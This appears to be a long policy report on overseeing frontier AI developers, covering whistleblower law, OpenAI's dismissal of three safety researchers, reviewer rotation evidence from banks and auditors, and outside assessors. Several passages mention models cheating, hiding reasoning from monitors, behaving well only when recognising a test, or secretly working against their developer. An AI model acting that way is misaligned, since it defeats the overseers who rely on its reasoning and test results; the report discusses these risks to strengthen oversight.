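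Contractors have no protection under the act, even though developers often hire them to attack models and look for weaknesses. A California Assembly committee's analysis lists the removal of contractors from the bill's coverage among the amendments. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late changes narrowed eligibility for protection. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, thought the act fell short but welcomed the secure channel and the requirement to tell employees their rights, since protections can't encourage employees to speak up if they don't know about them.

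By the start of 2027, the Attorney General must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These will give outsiders a first idea of how many people use the law. LawAI doubts that the Attorney General has a clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, so some protected reports may lead to no action.

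### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and more dangers than California's law. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. California's law has similar wording but requires that the danger come from a catastrophic risk.

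Sayidali and her co-authors, who campaign for whistleblowers, consider a hypothetical employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told the government. It is unclear whether present law would protect that employee. California's threshold would be hard to meet, because few people could have said beforehand that the damage might exceed $1 billion. Under the federal bill, the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific. Federal employees have had a similar standard for decades, and Sayidali and her co-authors note that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak.

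In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and it was still pending in early November. It will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. Grassley, a Republican, will therefore no longer chair the Judiciary Committee. The bill has support in both parties and may well return, but its backers will have to start again unless the protections pass first as part of the defence bill.

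### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026, the date given in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The most detailed account of what led to the dismissals is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

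Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff read this text to catch a model that is cheating or planning something it shouldn't. During the summer, people at several companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody could read. Balesni said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he had shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

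Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help. On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear.

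OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it wrote that its investigation had uncovered more than the researchers described in their public letter. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

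The three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Balesni called the firing "pretextual". Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

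Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI has not published its evidence. It may have good reasons, since the evidence could contain the secrets it is protecting. It had also let Balesni argue his case to senior people for months, which is weak evidence that it did not want to silence him. But if OpenAI had clear proof of a violation, it could at least have told the three in writing what they were accused of doing.

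The effect on colleagues is the same whoever is right. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but their caution would be reasonable, because nobody outside the investigation can say which message was judged unacceptable, and the safest course is to send none. David Robinson, who left OpenAI at about the same time, mainly blamed its pace. Staff may now feel that they have too little time to object and that objecting is too risky.

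OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denied the allegation. No public finding has settled either dispute.

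### Why secrecy and dissent collide

An engineer who thinks a valve is unsafe can describe it to a regulator without revealing many secrets. The three researchers were worried about a model's design, which is among an AI company's most valuable secrets. An outside expert can't tell whether their worry is justified without knowing the design, but disclosing it may give away something competitors would pay a great deal for, and perhaps help others build the less readable models the researchers want to prevent.

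Disappearing messages make the problem worse because they destroy the record that could show whether Korbak had kept to the rules. He called them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect secrets from anyone who later steals the phone. But once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor Korbak can use them to prove whether he passed on a secret.

Wider access for evaluators does not remove the conflict. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems and told its employees to share information with them. It excluded some categories of information, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. An Anthropic researcher with the same worry as Balesni would therefore have a clear way to raise most other concerns with METR, but not that one.

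California's law would not have covered the conversations with Greenblatt or METR, because outside evaluators are not among the people employees may report to. It might cover Balesni's discussions with the board member and the executive, if he reasonably believed that unreadable models posed a danger on the scale the law requires. A company can therefore punish an employee for talking to outside evaluators while insisting that it welcomes internal discussion, and an employee who has done both may struggle to show which conversation led to his firing.

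Koch (2026), writing with two others who support AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that this makes voluntary oversight unreliable. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI had signed a White House accord in which it committed to work with an outside auditor. If OpenAI's account is true, the dismissals were for mishandling secrets and are compatible with that commitment. But auditors depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees need to know beforehand what they may say. Korbak has asked for clear rules on this. Companies could also give staff an approved channel to each evaluator that keeps every message, with a copy held outside the company.

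### What an independent adjudicator would add

An adjudicator from outside OpenAI could read the security team's findings and the rules the three had agreed to, and check whether someone had authorised the conversations. The strongest evidence might be how OpenAI treated other people who used Signal with outsiders, but only the company can see those cases now. OpenAI's explanation would look weak if engineers who had never criticised anything did the same and kept their jobs, while the researchers' explanation would look weak if the company had dismissed those engineers too.

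None of this would require publishing a secret. Courts already hear trade-secret disputes behind closed doors, and an adjudicator could publish a finding while keeping the evidence confidential. Under California's standard of proof, once the three had shown that a protected report had probably contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to show clearly that it would have dismissed them anyway.

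A company could appoint an adjudicator without waiting for a law, but employees would have reason to distrust one chosen and paid by their employer. Companies already use private arbitration clauses to keep disputes out of public view, which is why the federal proposals would bar clauses that employees sign before a dispute arises. To earn employees' trust, a company would have to let both sides choose the adjudicator, publish the findings and leave employees free to go to court.

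It would also be slow. A judge can order a company to reinstate an employee while a case continues, and California's law tells courts to consider the effect on other employees when deciding this. Even so, a ruling will usually come long after the release that the employee objected to. The ruling mainly helps the next person, who can see that a false accusation would probably fail.

An employment judge also cannot determine whether Balesni was right about unreadable models. His objection had reached a board member and a senior executive by August, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in September. Koch notes that OpenAI's paper describes Astra as harder to monitor. After the dismissals, the company's research leaders wrote that they agreed with the three about keeping models monitorable. They have not explained what the objection changed about Astra, if anything. To find that out, OpenAI would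 need a process closer to the NRC's panel, in which reviewers are allowed to see the design and give a written answer that the objector can appeal.

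## Whether fresh reviewers see more than experienced ones

Judging an objection to a model's design requires understanding the design, and the people who understand it best have usually worked with the company's models for years. They know which tests have given the company misleading results and whom to ask about a strange result. But they have made friends on the teams they review and stopped noticing oddities that never caused trouble. They also have past approvals to defend. A reviewer who passed the invented developer's last three models on tests without tools cannot object to the fourth without casting doubt on the other three.

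Reviewer rotation loosens these attachments but gives up some of the knowledge. Researchers have studied both effects in banks, audit firms and factories.

### What an expected successor does

Reviewers can do better work when they know a successor will soon look at the same evidence. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, found this effect among loan officers at a large multinational bank in Argentina. The details here come from the paper's 2008 version, which covers 100 officers and 1,248 firms.

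Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated the firm's risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5 (riskiest). A bad rating therefore reflected badly on the officer's own lending. The bank's policy was to move a firm to another officer after about three years. The researchers compared the ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms, to tell a change in the officer's honesty from a change in the firm's risk.

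During the first two years, the officers' ratings became more optimistic and less useful. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, once the researchers adjusted for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when a handover was close, the difference was 28 percentage points. The bank's computer ratings, calculated from each firm's accounts and repayments without the officer's opinion, showed no such pattern.

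Officers had good reason to hide bad news, because one who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15 percent fewer firms. But the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large if the successor exposed the problem instead.

Hertzberg and colleagues explain the officers' behaviour with a model of reputation. Suppose the bank thinks an officer is equally likely to be good or poor at the job. A good officer's loans stay sound 80 percent of the time, and a poor one's 20 percent. When a loan is going bad, a good officer notices 75 percent of the time and a poor one 25 percent. Now suppose an officer has noticed that a loan is going bad and must decide whether to report it to the bank, which expects officers to keep quiet.

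| What happens | Bank's estimate of the chance that the officer is good |
|---|---|
| The officer reports the bad loan | 43% |
| The officer says nothing and nobody else looks | 50% |
| The officer says nothing and a successor finds the bad loan | 20% |
| The officer says nothing and a successor finds nothing | 60% |

If no successor is coming, the officer does better by saying nothing. If one is coming, the successor has an even chance of noticing the bad loan, so silence leads to an estimate of 20 or 60 percent, which averages 40. Reporting leads to an estimate of 43 percent, because the officer at least gets credit for noticing. These figures are invented, and a successor does not always make reporting the better choice. If good officers noticed only 70 percent of bad loans and poor ones 30 percent, reporting would lead to an estimate of 37 percent, and the officer would still do better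 by saying nothing.

Around a handover, the bank's new and old officers gave ratings that predicted default equally well. Ratings also improved in the third year for firms that ended up staying with the same officer, so the improvement came from officers expecting a successor. An AI developer could easily miss this benefit if new reviewers looked only at new models, because the old reviewers would not expect anyone to recheck their work. The company should have each new reviewer reopen some of the predecessor's approvals.

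The threat also had no effect on the oldest quarter of the officers, perhaps because their reputations were already settled. Senior people often conduct the most important reviews at an AI company, and they may not respond to such a threat either.

A successor can expose bad news only if the evidence is still available after the handover. In *Costs of Job Rotation* (2021), Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri study another bank that rotated its loan officers. They argue that rotation can do harm when an officer's knowledge is soft, meaning that nobody else can verify it. If a loan made on an officer's impression of the borrower goes bad after a handover, the bank cannot tell which officer to blame, so both have less incentive to make an effort.

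Much of what a reviewer knows about an AI model is soft in this sense. For example, a reviewer may suspect from a few odd answers that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. The reviewer can make this knowledge less soft by saving those answers and writing a dated note of the suspicion, so that a successor can test it and the company can later see who knew what.

### Audit partners in China and the United States

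China and the United States both require a listed company's audit firm to change the partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit, after five years. The results differ between the two countries.

In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied the corrections that Chinese auditors made to their clients' draft accounts. They found more corrections in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The rise in the last year resembles the change at the Argentine bank, and the rise in the first year suggests that new partners noticed some things their predecessors had missed or let pass.

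Fresh reviewers may help more where other checks are weak. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, followed 273 Chinese companies and found that audit quality improved in the three years after a mandatory rotation. The improvement was greatest in provinces where legal institutions were weak and no small group of firms dominated the audit market. They found no improvement in provinces with stronger legal institutions.

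In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) found, on average, no decline in audit quality over a partner's five years with a client and little benefit from the new partner's fresh look. They used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors, covering 3,333 clients of six large audit firms and 3,852 changes of partner from 2008 to 2014. The study concerns American auditors, who face lawsuits, inspections and close attention from investors. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, reaches the same conclusion.

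Clients announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a new partner took over, which is one sign of a fresh look. But this is weak evidence, because none of the many other measures of quality changed. The study also cannot show what would happen without rotation, because every partner faced the same five-year limit. Quality held up over those five years, but it might not over fifteen.

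Rotation cost the audit firms money, because new partners and their teams worked more hours in the first year while clients paid lower fees. For large, complicated clients, the successor often shadowed the outgoing partner, and the extra hours came before the handover. Shadowing preserves knowledge, but a successor who spends months learning from the old partner may also accept the things that partner has stopped questioning.

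Clients occasionally changed the whole audit firm, and Gipper and colleagues observed 431 such changes. New firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls, but PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to find fault with the new firm's first audit. The new auditors apparently noticed more of some problems but also made more mistakes.

A replaced reviewer may also come back, and a short break lets both sides plan for that return. China lets audit partners return to a former client after two years away, whereas American partners must wait five. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that Chinese partners were more likely to return to clients whose auditors had made larger corrections just before the two years ended. The returning partners then tended to treat those clients more favourably.

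### Inspectors who know the factory

Factory inspections help separate the effects of general experience from those of familiarity with one site. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), by George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah, compared U.S. Food and Drug Administration inspections of medical-device plants with later product recalls. Inspection results predicted recalls better when the investigator was new to the plant than after repeat visits by the same investigator.

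In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, but teams with more training and experience reported more. Neither study assigned inspectors at random, and an agency may send a familiar inspector to a plant for reasons related to the plant's record. Still, the results suggest rotating experienced inspectors among sites, which would keep their skill in use while limiting their familiarity with any one site. An AI company with several product lines could rotate its reviewers in the same way, but one with a single flagship model could not.

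### Two supervisors who undo each other's work

In the United States, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The bank does not choose whose turn it is. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this schedule to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Examiners scored each bank from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more concern.

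Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades but only 45 percent of the upgrades. The difference was largest in scores for bank management, where examiners have the most discretion. During the federal examiners' turns, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital. State examiners then reversed some of the downgrades, so a typical bank's rating went up and down depending on whether the examiner was federal or state.

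This leniency probably did harm. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and a wider gap at a bank predicted serious trouble there. State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high, which suggests that they worried about the effect on local lending and jobs. State regulators also had less money and fewer skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks.

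The study shows that a new examiner brings their employer's standards and concerns. It does not measure tenure, because both kinds of examiner keep coming back. Agarwal and colleagues found that oversight was tougher when both supervisors examined the banks each period, before the law introduced alternation to spare banks two examinations. An AI developer that alternated between a strict evaluator and a lenient one could therefore get weaker review than if it used the strict one every time. It could reduce this risk by requiring anyone who withdraws a predecessor's warning to explain what has changed.

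The banks also prepared for the tougher examiners, and some of the changes in their accounts began as the federal examiners' turn approached. Knowing the date in advance therefore affects the people under review as well as the reviewer. An AI team, for example, may clean up its records shortly before a new evaluator arrives.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Rotation does little good if each new reviewer depends on the same people as the last. In Gujarat, the law required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change who chose and paid the auditor for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

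At those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new terms, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution.

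Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference cannot come from the honesty or skill of particular firms. But the experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements. Many plants probably also got an auditor who was new to them. Even so, the 80 percent fall is far larger than any effect of rotation among American audit partners, who still worked for firms that the client paid.

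Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX shows the same problem among people with deep knowledge. The aviation regulator, the FAA, has too few specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some Boeing employees approve designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers, and they reported to it, but from 2009 Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers.

The House transportation committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX after two of the aircraft crashed. Its 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the new flight-control software activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the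 agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

Replacing these engineers every three years would have put new people under the same managers. In December 2020, Congress instead required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer selects for this work and prohibited managers from interfering with them. Boeing still pays the engineers, so the reform addresses how they are selected more than how they are paid.

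### The rotating chair at OpenAI

OpenAI rotates the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group, which advises company leaders on whether a model is safe to release. A spokesperson told Obsolete for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (2025) that the one-year terms were meant to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". At the time, Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had led the group for about two months.

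A one-year term covers about three major launches and is short enough to limit the drift towards optimism that took two years to develop at the Argentine bank. But it leaves little time to learn from a mistaken approval. The company's leaders also still choose each new chair, and judging by the Gujarat results, that power seems to matter more than whether the term is one year or two.

OpenAI's safety staff have also changed jobs, but not on a set schedule. The company removed Aleksander Mądry as head of its Preparedness team in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post the following spring. When moves are unplanned, an organization loses knowledge, and nobody gets the advance warning that improved the loan officers' ratings. A former employee told Obsolete that it had been impossible to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or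 who was working on them. A new chair would then have trouble finding the old approvals, let alone checking them.

### OpenAI's four outside assessors

OpenAI has long invited outsiders to test its models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could use the final model and read the model's unedited reasoning, but it had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

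An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to its internal models, data and staff. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having such evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. thezvi sets out the terms:

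| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
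| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

The assessors can get material that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with the engineers responsible. OpenAI wrote that this access would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". The Geek, a Russian technology site, reports that OpenAI can withhold some information from Apollo for security or technical reasons, or to protect its intellectual property.

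Apollo has more freedom to publish than METR had in June. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It faces a tighter limit on publishing what employees say. If an engineer mentions that a monitor often fails, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

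Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues in thezvi that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot read Slack, where staff discuss their daily work, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. He adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. All three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also see the agreements as a retreat. They are in a dispute with the company, but one, Mikita Balesni, says that before he left he had asked colleagues why OpenAI was bargaining over access Altman had promised.

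OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning the September pledge. On the terms known so far, Mowshowitz is right that the agreements don't give reviewers the access an employee has. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin thought METR's assignment was very narrow but the agreements were a reasonable first step towards broader ones. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That assessment would come closer to showing whether anyone acts on what a reviewer finds.

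The short engagements also combine some disadvantages of both kinds of reviewer. Six weeks is hardly enough to learn how a large company trains its models, so the assessors will depend on staff to show them where to look. They also have reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which must agree to any further engagement. Even an unpaid evaluator such as METR needs access, which a company can withdraw as easily as a fee. Goodfire's position is further complicated because, according to The Information, OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had declined.

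### Evaluators at Anthropic and the White House accord

Anthropic gives METR's staff more access than OpenAI does. METR's study of Anthropic this autumn shows that outsiders can learn enough in a few months to dispute an official risk report. If METR's staff stay for years, they will know more but find it harder to be blunt with people they see every day.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces this problem with the inspectors it keeps full-time at nuclear plants. The commission pays them and normally moves them within seven years. Seven years would be far too long at an AI company, where a reviewer might approve more than twenty major models in that time. But the commission's arrangement shows that inspectors can work at a plant every day without depending on its owner for their jobs.

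The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could bring outside auditors to more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on September 29. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If each company selects and pays its own auditor, the system will resemble Gujarat's before the experiment, when the law required audits and auditors reported what their clients wanted.

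*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to keep auditors independent of the AI companies they audit. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to AI companies and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting the new job. A body modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board would check the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company.

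Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels by how much confidence a reader can place in them. The lowest level is the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. They want the leading developers to reach the next level soon, which would give auditors deeper access and extend scrutiny to the whole organization. They do not think the top level, where an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, is feasible yet. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably gain work if companies adopted the plan, are among the many authors. But the proposed rules on payment and disclosure would also restrict these organizations, which makes that part of the proposal more credible.

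The proposal also includes continuous monitoring, with audit findings that expire when the facts behind them change. This would weaken the case for keeping one reviewer for a long time, because automated records could preserve much of the routine knowledge when reviewers change. A new reviewer would mainly need to learn what nobody had written down.

### A trial of different terms

If several AI developers pooled their smaller releases, they could find out how long a reviewer should stay with one product team. They would assign reviewers to teams at random, for announced terms of six months, eighteen months or three years. Researchers would plant flaws in the evidence that teams submit and remove them before any release. Reviewers would know that some of the evidence contained planted flaws, but not which evidence.

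The trial would need to distinguish reviewers who miss a flaw from those who notice it but don't report it. Reviewers could keep a private log for the researchers alongside their official reviews. A flaw that appeared only in the log would suggest reluctance to report it, and one missing from both would suggest the reviewer hadn't noticed it. Some reviewers might leave flaws out of the log too, so outside specialists should recheck a sample of approvals.

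Half the reviewers on each term would learn at the start that a successor would reopen their approvals. The team's own managers would choose half the reviewers and set their pay, and a central office would do this for the rest. The companies could then compare the effects of tenure, an expected successor and independent selection in one trial.

A study comparing the two groups would have to be fairly large. If experienced reviewers caught 60 percent of the planted flaws and newcomers 45 percent, researchers would need results on about 170 flaws from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because one reviewer's results on different flaws are not independent. Few companies have enough reviewers to run such a study alone.

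If reviewers missed fewer flaws as their first year went on but began leaving flaws out of official reviews after their second, a term of about eighteen months would make sense. If reviewers chosen by the central office reported nearly everything they noticed, companies could let them stay longer and keep their knowledge. The worst result for OpenAI's present arrangement would be that reviewers chosen by management kept quiet about flaws however long they served, because appointing a new chair every year would not fix that.

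## Whether supervisors should judge results or procedures

In an outcome-focused review, the supervisor examines what the organization decided, whether its safeguards work, and what risk remains. Independence and ample time don't guarantee this kind of review, because a reviewer can spend all of that time reading policies.

At the invented AI developer, she would pick several past releases herself, so the company could not offer its best ones, and find out what the people who approved each one had known. She would then test a safeguard, for example by sending harmful requests to the product customers use and counting how many its filters let through. Finally, she would ask what could still go wrong if every safeguard worked as well as it did in her tests, and whether anyone had knowingly accepted that risk. She would care about a missing form only if it had led to a problem she found in these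 checks.

### The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank

In August 2017 Australia's financial crime agency sued Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest financial institution, for repeatedly breaching money-laundering law. The bank had already had several scandals, including one over insurance policies that used an outdated definition of a heart attack. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, appointed a panel of three to find out why such a profitable bank kept getting into trouble. The panel's report, *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018), described a system for managing operational risk that "worked better on paper than in practice".

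The bank used the three lines model, kept a database of thousands of risks and incidents, and had a 119-page guide to managing them. Until August 2017, its board had five measures of operational and compliance risk. One was the number of incidents staff had failed to record within five business days, and another was how long the bank took to tell regulators about significant breaches. Both measured how promptly incidents were reported, so a bank could score perfectly on them while its incidents got worse.

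The panel asked what happened to problems after staff recorded them. The bank's internal auditors had checked problems that business units marked as closed and found that 12 percent of closures in the first half of 2016 left some of the risk in place. In an earlier check on money-laundering controls, four of five closures had not fully dealt with the risk. A supervisor can find such failures without a huge sample, because if 12 percent of closures are unsound, a random sample of 25 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.88²⁵).

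One of the panel's case studies began in December 2011, when managers learned of gaps in a business unit's controls. They did not act until APRA required it a year later. The bank started a project to fix the gaps in May 2013 and ended it in January 2015, although its auditors had reported that there was too little evidence to close some of the problems. It resumed the project after a damning audit that October and did not confirm that the gaps were closed until March 2018. At several points in those six years, the bank would have told a supervisor who asked that it had a plan to fix the gaps.

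Good results had helped to hide all this. The panel heard that people at the bank assumed their controls were satisfactory because losses had been low. Directors saw that the bank ranked first among its main rivals for average customer satisfaction, but they received no figures on complaints, so they couldn't see how it had treated the customers who fared worst. A supervisor who looked only at profits, losses and satisfaction would have found little cause for concern.

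Even the bank's estimate of its remaining risk was doubtful. In December 2017, the share of risks it still rated as high after controls was within its limit. But in two areas, security and resilience, it rated more than a fifth of the key controls on its most serious risks as marginal or unsatisfactory. A supervisor focused on outcomes would ask how the remaining risk could be so low with such weak controls.

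The panel drew on more than 90 interviews, about 6,000 survey responses and over 10,000 documents, but it did not conduct a forensic audit, and many of its best figures came from the bank's own auditors. It also started after the scandals, so it knew roughly where to look. APRA had less information in December 2015, when it told the bank that its system was "not effectively identifying, escalating, and addressing significant operational risks". The bank rejected that broader conclusion. APRA's criticism of how the bank managed risk came more than a year before the lawsuit.

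Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018) reported that APRA made Commonwealth Bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital after the inquiry. The bank also agreed to a plan answering every recommendation, with an independent reviewer reporting to APRA every three months (Commonwealth Bank, 2018). It finished the plan in October 2021. Completing 35 recommendations is a measure of procedure, and the chief executive, Matt Comyn, seemed aware of this. He said that the bank now had to demonstrate that the changes were "sustained and continuously improved" (Commonwealth Bank, 2021).

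### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, grew quickly on deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, which the Federal Reserve (2023) published seven weeks after the bank collapsed. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that the Fed's supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. KQED reports that the review also blamed the Fed's own policies, including 2019 rule changes that spared all but the biggest banks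 from strict scrutiny and a shift towards less assertive supervision. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) notes that the review conceded tougher requirements might not have saved the bank.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Advocates of outcome-focused supervision can argue that examiners wrote these findings and still let the bank keep investments that could ruin it. Their opponents can answer that examiners saw the bank's weak governance in time, since they criticised its board, risk management and internal audit in May 2022, ten months before depositors fled.

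Both are right about what happened, but examiners cannot tell from one failed bank which sign is more useful. They would need to know how many other banks had a similar list of findings and survived.

The bank's model indicated that higher interest rates could cost the bank more than its own limits allowed. In April 2022, with little evidence, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. The estimated risk fell, although the bonds were the same. An examiner who asks for a risk estimate instead of a policy therefore still has to find out how the bank produced the estimate.

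### The new American rules

In 2025, the Federal Reserve issued guidance instructing its examiners to put material financial risk first. The other two federal bank supervisors, the OCC and the FDIC, went further and wrote a similar priority into a regulation. They adopted it on August 27, 2026, effective November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

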